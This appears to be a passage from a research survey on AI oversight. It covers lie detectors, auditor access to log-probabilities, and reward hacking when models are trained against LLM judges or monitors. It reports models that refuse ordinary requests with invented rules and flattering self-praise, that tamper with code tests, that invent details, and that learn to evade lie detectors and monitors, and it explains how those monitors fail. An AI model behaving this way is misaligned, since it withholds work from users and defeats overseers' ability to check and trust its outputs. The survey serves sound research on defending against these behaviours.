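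Dingeto tested this on Gemma 2 9B by sorting the model's hidden answers by its confidence in the wrong option. The detector used only the shape of the output distribution, including the highest probability and the gap to the next one. As confidence rose, its AUROC for separating hidden from honest answers fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the activation detector's stayed near 0.95. The test used one small model that was prompted to conceal, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the reason for the decline probably does. The shape of a confident distribution doesn't indicate whether the model believes the option it chose.

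The activation detector needs a list of candidate answers. The version for deployed models also needs a copy of the model from before the training or modification that led it to conceal. Training can also teach a model to evade an internal monitor.

### What log-probabilities add for an auditor

Outside auditors often have to negotiate for access because companies worry about trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each level of access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to detect lies in replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each network received either the text of a reply alone, the text with its word probabilities, or both of these plus the activations of progressively more layers, starting from the output. They also varied the size of the network and the number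 of replies, which ranged from 100 to 3,000.

They conclude that "only the first hidden layer of access is crucial" for detecting lies. Access began at the output, so this most likely means the layer nearest it. By that account, neither moving from text to log-probabilities nor gaining access to further layers was decisive. More replies and larger networks helped modestly.

Log-probabilities may still be useful to auditors. The networks judged existing replies, so the study doesn't cover an auditor who asks follow-up questions and reads the yes/no probabilities. Goyal and colleagues also describe their results as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

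More access didn't always improve detection of kinds of lie that the networks hadn't seen in training, though larger networks still helped. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect therefore can't assume that more access will make up for unrepresentative training examples.

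## What happens when a model is trained against a judge's score?

A developer can use a judge's score to train the evaluated model as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If a certain phrase raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.70, responses with that phrase score higher, and the model gradually uses it more often, even though the judge's probabilities are never part of the model's input.

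Hiding the logits therefore gives no protection by itself. Training pushes the model to raise any reading used as a reward, and the model may end up *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing the task better.

### A verdict or a probability as the reward

GRPO, a common training method, compares responses to the same prompt. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for response *i*, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the response's *advantage* is

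$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model fails a hard problem in all eight attempts, and the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02 for seven of them and 0.05 for the eighth. If the reward is the verdict (1 for "Yes", 0 for "No"), all eight rewards are 0 and give no direction for updating the model. If the reward is instead the probability of "Yes", which is the expected value of that 0-or-1 score, the eighth attempt has an advantage of 2.47 and the others have −0.35.

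The advantages would be exactly the same if the eighth attempt had scored 1 and the rest 0, because dividing by *s* removes the size of the gap. A difference of 0.03 therefore affects training as strongly as the difference between a pass and a fail. This speeds up learning if the eighth attempt got further with the problem, but if it only sounded more confident, the model learns to sound confident just as quickly.

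A stated score can also fail to show which attempts in a group are better. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge adds nothing to the ranking within a group if it gives every attempt the same score, such as "95".

The developer can also use the logarithm of the probability. Here are the advantages for four responses to one prompt under each reward:

| Judge's probability of "Yes" | Reward: verdict | Reward: probability | Reward: log-probability |
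|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.87 | −0.89 | −1.09 |
| 0.05 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The log-probability separates the two weak responses most clearly, and the plain probability does the same for the two strong ones.

### Do graded rewards work better?

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compares these rewards using an unusual question. A small Qwen2.5 model answered questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether it had written each answer itself. The judge claimed correct answers more readily than wrong ones, so learning to pass as DeepSeek also made the small model more accurate. A pilot measured the gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

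| Reward | Math | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Log-odds | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Probability | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Verdict | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Each row comes from one training run per subject, and the averages have standard errors of about two points. The log-probability probably beat the verdict, but the order of the rows between them could be due to chance.

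A binary reward gives training no direction when every attempt at a question receives the same reward. In the main experiment, which used four attempts per question, an automatic correctness check gave all four the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups, depending on the subject. The log-probability gave all four the same reward in at most 1.1% of groups.

The extra detail was only partly informative. When all four programs failed their tests, the program that passed more of the individual checks got the higher reward in 61.8% of pairs, and the worse program got it in the rest. On database queries, the judge's average probability for wrong answers rose from between 0.36 and 0.40 in the first pass through the training questions to between 0.47 and 0.49 in the second. The judge had become more likely to reward wrong answers, though some of those answers may have been closer to correct.

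*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) made a similar comparison with judges that had a reference answer. On math, models trained on the verdict and models trained on the token probability scored within 0.8 points of each other. The paper suggests that the judges were so confident in their math verdicts that the two rewards were nearly the same. On college-level questions from many subjects, training on the probability gave better results in four of six set-ups, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and slightly worse results in the other two. One of the training judges also graded the final test, so part of the gain could come from the models learning to give answers that this judge scores highly.

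Graded rewards don't require log-probabilities. In a further test, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* asked a GPT-5 Mini judge for ten verdicts per answer and based the reward on the count. The trained model's accuracy rose by 7 to 16 points in three subjects but fell from 55.7% to 33.1% in math, because the model drifted into a format that the answer checker didn't accept, while the judge kept claiming the model's answers.

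### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what models learn from such rewards. It examines whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the *gold-standard judge*, and its scores from 0 to 9 stood in for true quality. Smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on about 164,000 of these scores. Judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to predict the score directly. Judges with reasoning, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to score accurately.

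Liu and colleagues then trained three evaluated models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They used the expected score as the reward because it has a finer scale. They did not use the gold-standard judge in this training, but they used it to score the evaluated models' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

With judges that didn't reason, most evaluated models eventually got the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. A larger judge delayed this decline, but neither it nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such a penalty prevented excessive hacking of a small judge that graded math answers and had access to the correct answers.

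When models were trained against judges that reasoned, the gold-standard judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the responses of the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it scored well by refusing ordinary requests, justifying the refusals with invented rules and praising its own response. They inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used this strategy. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the judge still gave it high scores.

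The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses in the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. This small Llama model scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen models didn't do as well.

### What the reasoning contributed

Agreement with the gold-standard judge before training didn't predict which judges would stay reliable once a model was trained against their scores. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement.

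| Judge | Agreement | Did the gold-standard judge end up giving high scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 0.859 | Yes |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 0.893 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 0.860 | No |

The most important result is in the last row, where a judge that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning was hacked in the same way as the judges that didn't reason. Reasoning wasn't enough by itself. Imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning helped, and longer reasoning helped more. Judges that imitated short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, allowed more hacking than those that imitated about 200 tokens, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens had the best results.

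A plausible explanation is that the small judge, by imitating the larger gold-standard judge, learned its blind spots along with its standards, so an evaluated model that learned to fool the small judge also fooled the gold-standard one. This is arguably worse for an overseer than ordinary reward hacking, because checking with the stronger judge no longer reveals the problem.

The study did not test whether logits are easier or harder to game than written scores, because every judge that rated single responses supplied an expected score rather than its written rating. Reasoning also usually narrows the distribution over ratings, so the two groups of judges probably differed in how finely graded their rewards were.

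Liu and colleagues also trained judges that compare two responses, and rewarded each model for the share of comparisons it won, counted from plain verdicts. As before, the model trained against the judge without reasoning hacked its reward, and the one trained against the reasoning judge learned to mislead GPT-4.1 as well. Reward hacking therefore doesn't depend on reading probabilities, though this wasn't a controlled comparison of the two kinds of reward.

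### When the model is its own judge

In all of these experiments, training left the judge unchanged. If the evaluated model judges itself, an update can raise the reward by changing how the model judges.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist and rewards the share of requirements that a judge marks as met. A response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3, so the model can learn even when no response is fully correct, but it is also rewarded for incomplete work. Training with a separate judge raised scores on an instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points. When one model both answered and judged, its measured reward rose while its test score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. As the judge, it had drifted towards answering "Yes" to every checklist item.

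Dash and colleagues reduced the drift by continuing to train the judging side on labelled examples and by penalizing a general rise in approval. Without these measures, a yes/no probability of 0.9 late in training may mean something quite different than it did at the start.

### Training with a lie detector

The lie detectors in the previous section were evaluated on models that had not been trained against them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a detector influences training. Their detector was a probe on activations, not a reading of token probabilities, but the incentives are similar.

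They built 65,000 conversations in which the prompt contains certain facts and a user asks about them. Each conversation has a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicts the facts. The detector learned from 5% of the conversations and then helped to label the rest. Cundy and Gleave assumed that people prefer a lie they don't notice, so an undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labeller preferred the truth with probability

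$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \sigma(R_{\text{truth}} - R_{\text{lie}})$$

which is 0.27 against an undetected lie and 0.88 against a detected one.

Three things decided whether the trained model became honest or evasive.

The first was the detector's recall. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their replies when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, and in fewer than 25% when it caught over 80%. With few undetected lies in the data, the models had few examples of evasion to learn from.

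The second was the training method. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of reply pairs, without using new replies that the model generates during training. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall.

The third was how close training kept the model to its original, honest version. At a recall of about 68%, strengthening the penalty for moving away from that version cut the share of lies from as much as 95% to about 25%. At a recall of about 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

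Simple arithmetic shows how much the GRPO models must have learned about the detector. If it catches a share *R* of lies, an average lie is worth

$$2(1-R) - R = 2 - 3R$$

which beats the truth's value of 1 only if *R* is below one third. At a recall of 60%, an average lie is worth just 0.2. Lying paid off there only because the models found the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

Training against a detector can still leave signs of lying in its scores. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its replies. Nearly all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. This is probably because the labels recorded only whether the detector fired, so training didn't reward the model for lowering its scores any further. A penalty that increased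 with the score might have removed the remaining signal too.

The detector always read the original model's activations, even when it scored the trained model's replies, so the trained models could evade it only by producing different text, not by changing their own activations. The labels were simulated, and most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

### Which weakness does training find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a particular model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a model would exploit first during training. They studied judges that compare math answers with a reference and sometimes accept responses that contain no real answer.

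Training can reinforce a bad response only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. For a given type of bad response, let *p* be the share of the model's responses that are of this type, *f* the share of them that the judge accepts, and *N* the number of responses per training step. The *exposure* is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

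Suppose *N* is 256. A type that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces in 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.7. A second type that the judge accepts 50% of the time and the model produces in 4% of responses has an exposure of 5.1. Training should find the second type first, although a test of the judge alone would rank it as less serious.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 36 runs with seven judges. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs. The type it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six. Predictions recorded before further runs correctly named the first exploited type in all six runs with a choice of two, and in three of four runs in which a rule blocked one type. Blocking the type that had been exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the model exploited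 another.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The exploitable judges accepted about 20% of responses on these problems and about 65% on easy ones. As a result, the advantage of a wrongly accepted response within its group was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet on hard problems it was exploited in all three of its runs, and the original was exploited in one.

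Only 19 of the model's 174,760 ordinary responses fell into any of the 14 types of exploitation under study, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its fine-tuning data. In control runs without those examples, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The study also used the judge's plain verdicts as rewards. If the reward were an expected score instead, a bad response could be reinforced without the judge's approval if it scored higher than the other attempts, so the acceptance rate could understate the risk.

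### Penalizing what a monitor catches

A developer can also keep the original reward and add a penalty when a second system, a *monitor*, detects reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3 4B on three tasks. The model could cheat by interfering with the tests of its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or inventing details for a biography.

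The monitors were probes and language-model judges. The judges wrote a suspicion score from 0 to 10, which is a stated score, not a logit readout. Wong and colleagues set the threshold to allow at most 5% false positives. Because the main judge gave only whole numbers, its closest usable threshold apparently allowed 3.5%, which is another drawback of coarse scores.

On the coding task, most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking. Artificial monitors did better than real ones of the same accuracy. Wong and colleagues made the artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels, so their errors had no pattern for the model to exploit. Real monitors make systematic errors. For example, the main judge missed cheating more often when it came with an explanation, and such explanations became more common during training.

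Four judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. Reasoning made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate, possibly because GLM gave more weight to the trained model's misleading justifications when it reasoned. These results and those of Liu and colleagues suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume a reasoning judge is harder to game.

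Switching judges after training doesn't fully restore accuracy either. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training.

Wong and colleagues compared a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty above the threshold, and *screening*, which drops flagged responses from training. As with the form of the reward, stronger signals suppressed cheating better but taught more evasion. When the weight of the proportional penalty was doubled, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers. Screening with a probe stopped the model from learning to shift its activations, although the model could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

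Better design helped on the other two tasks. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier problems, agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 23 points compared with training without a monitor, to the level of a model whose reward had no loophole. Invented biographical details, which the simple judge penalty had not reduced, fell by 86 points. The best probe reduced them by only 9 points. That probe caught 68% of the cheating in its own training data, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during reinforcement learning.
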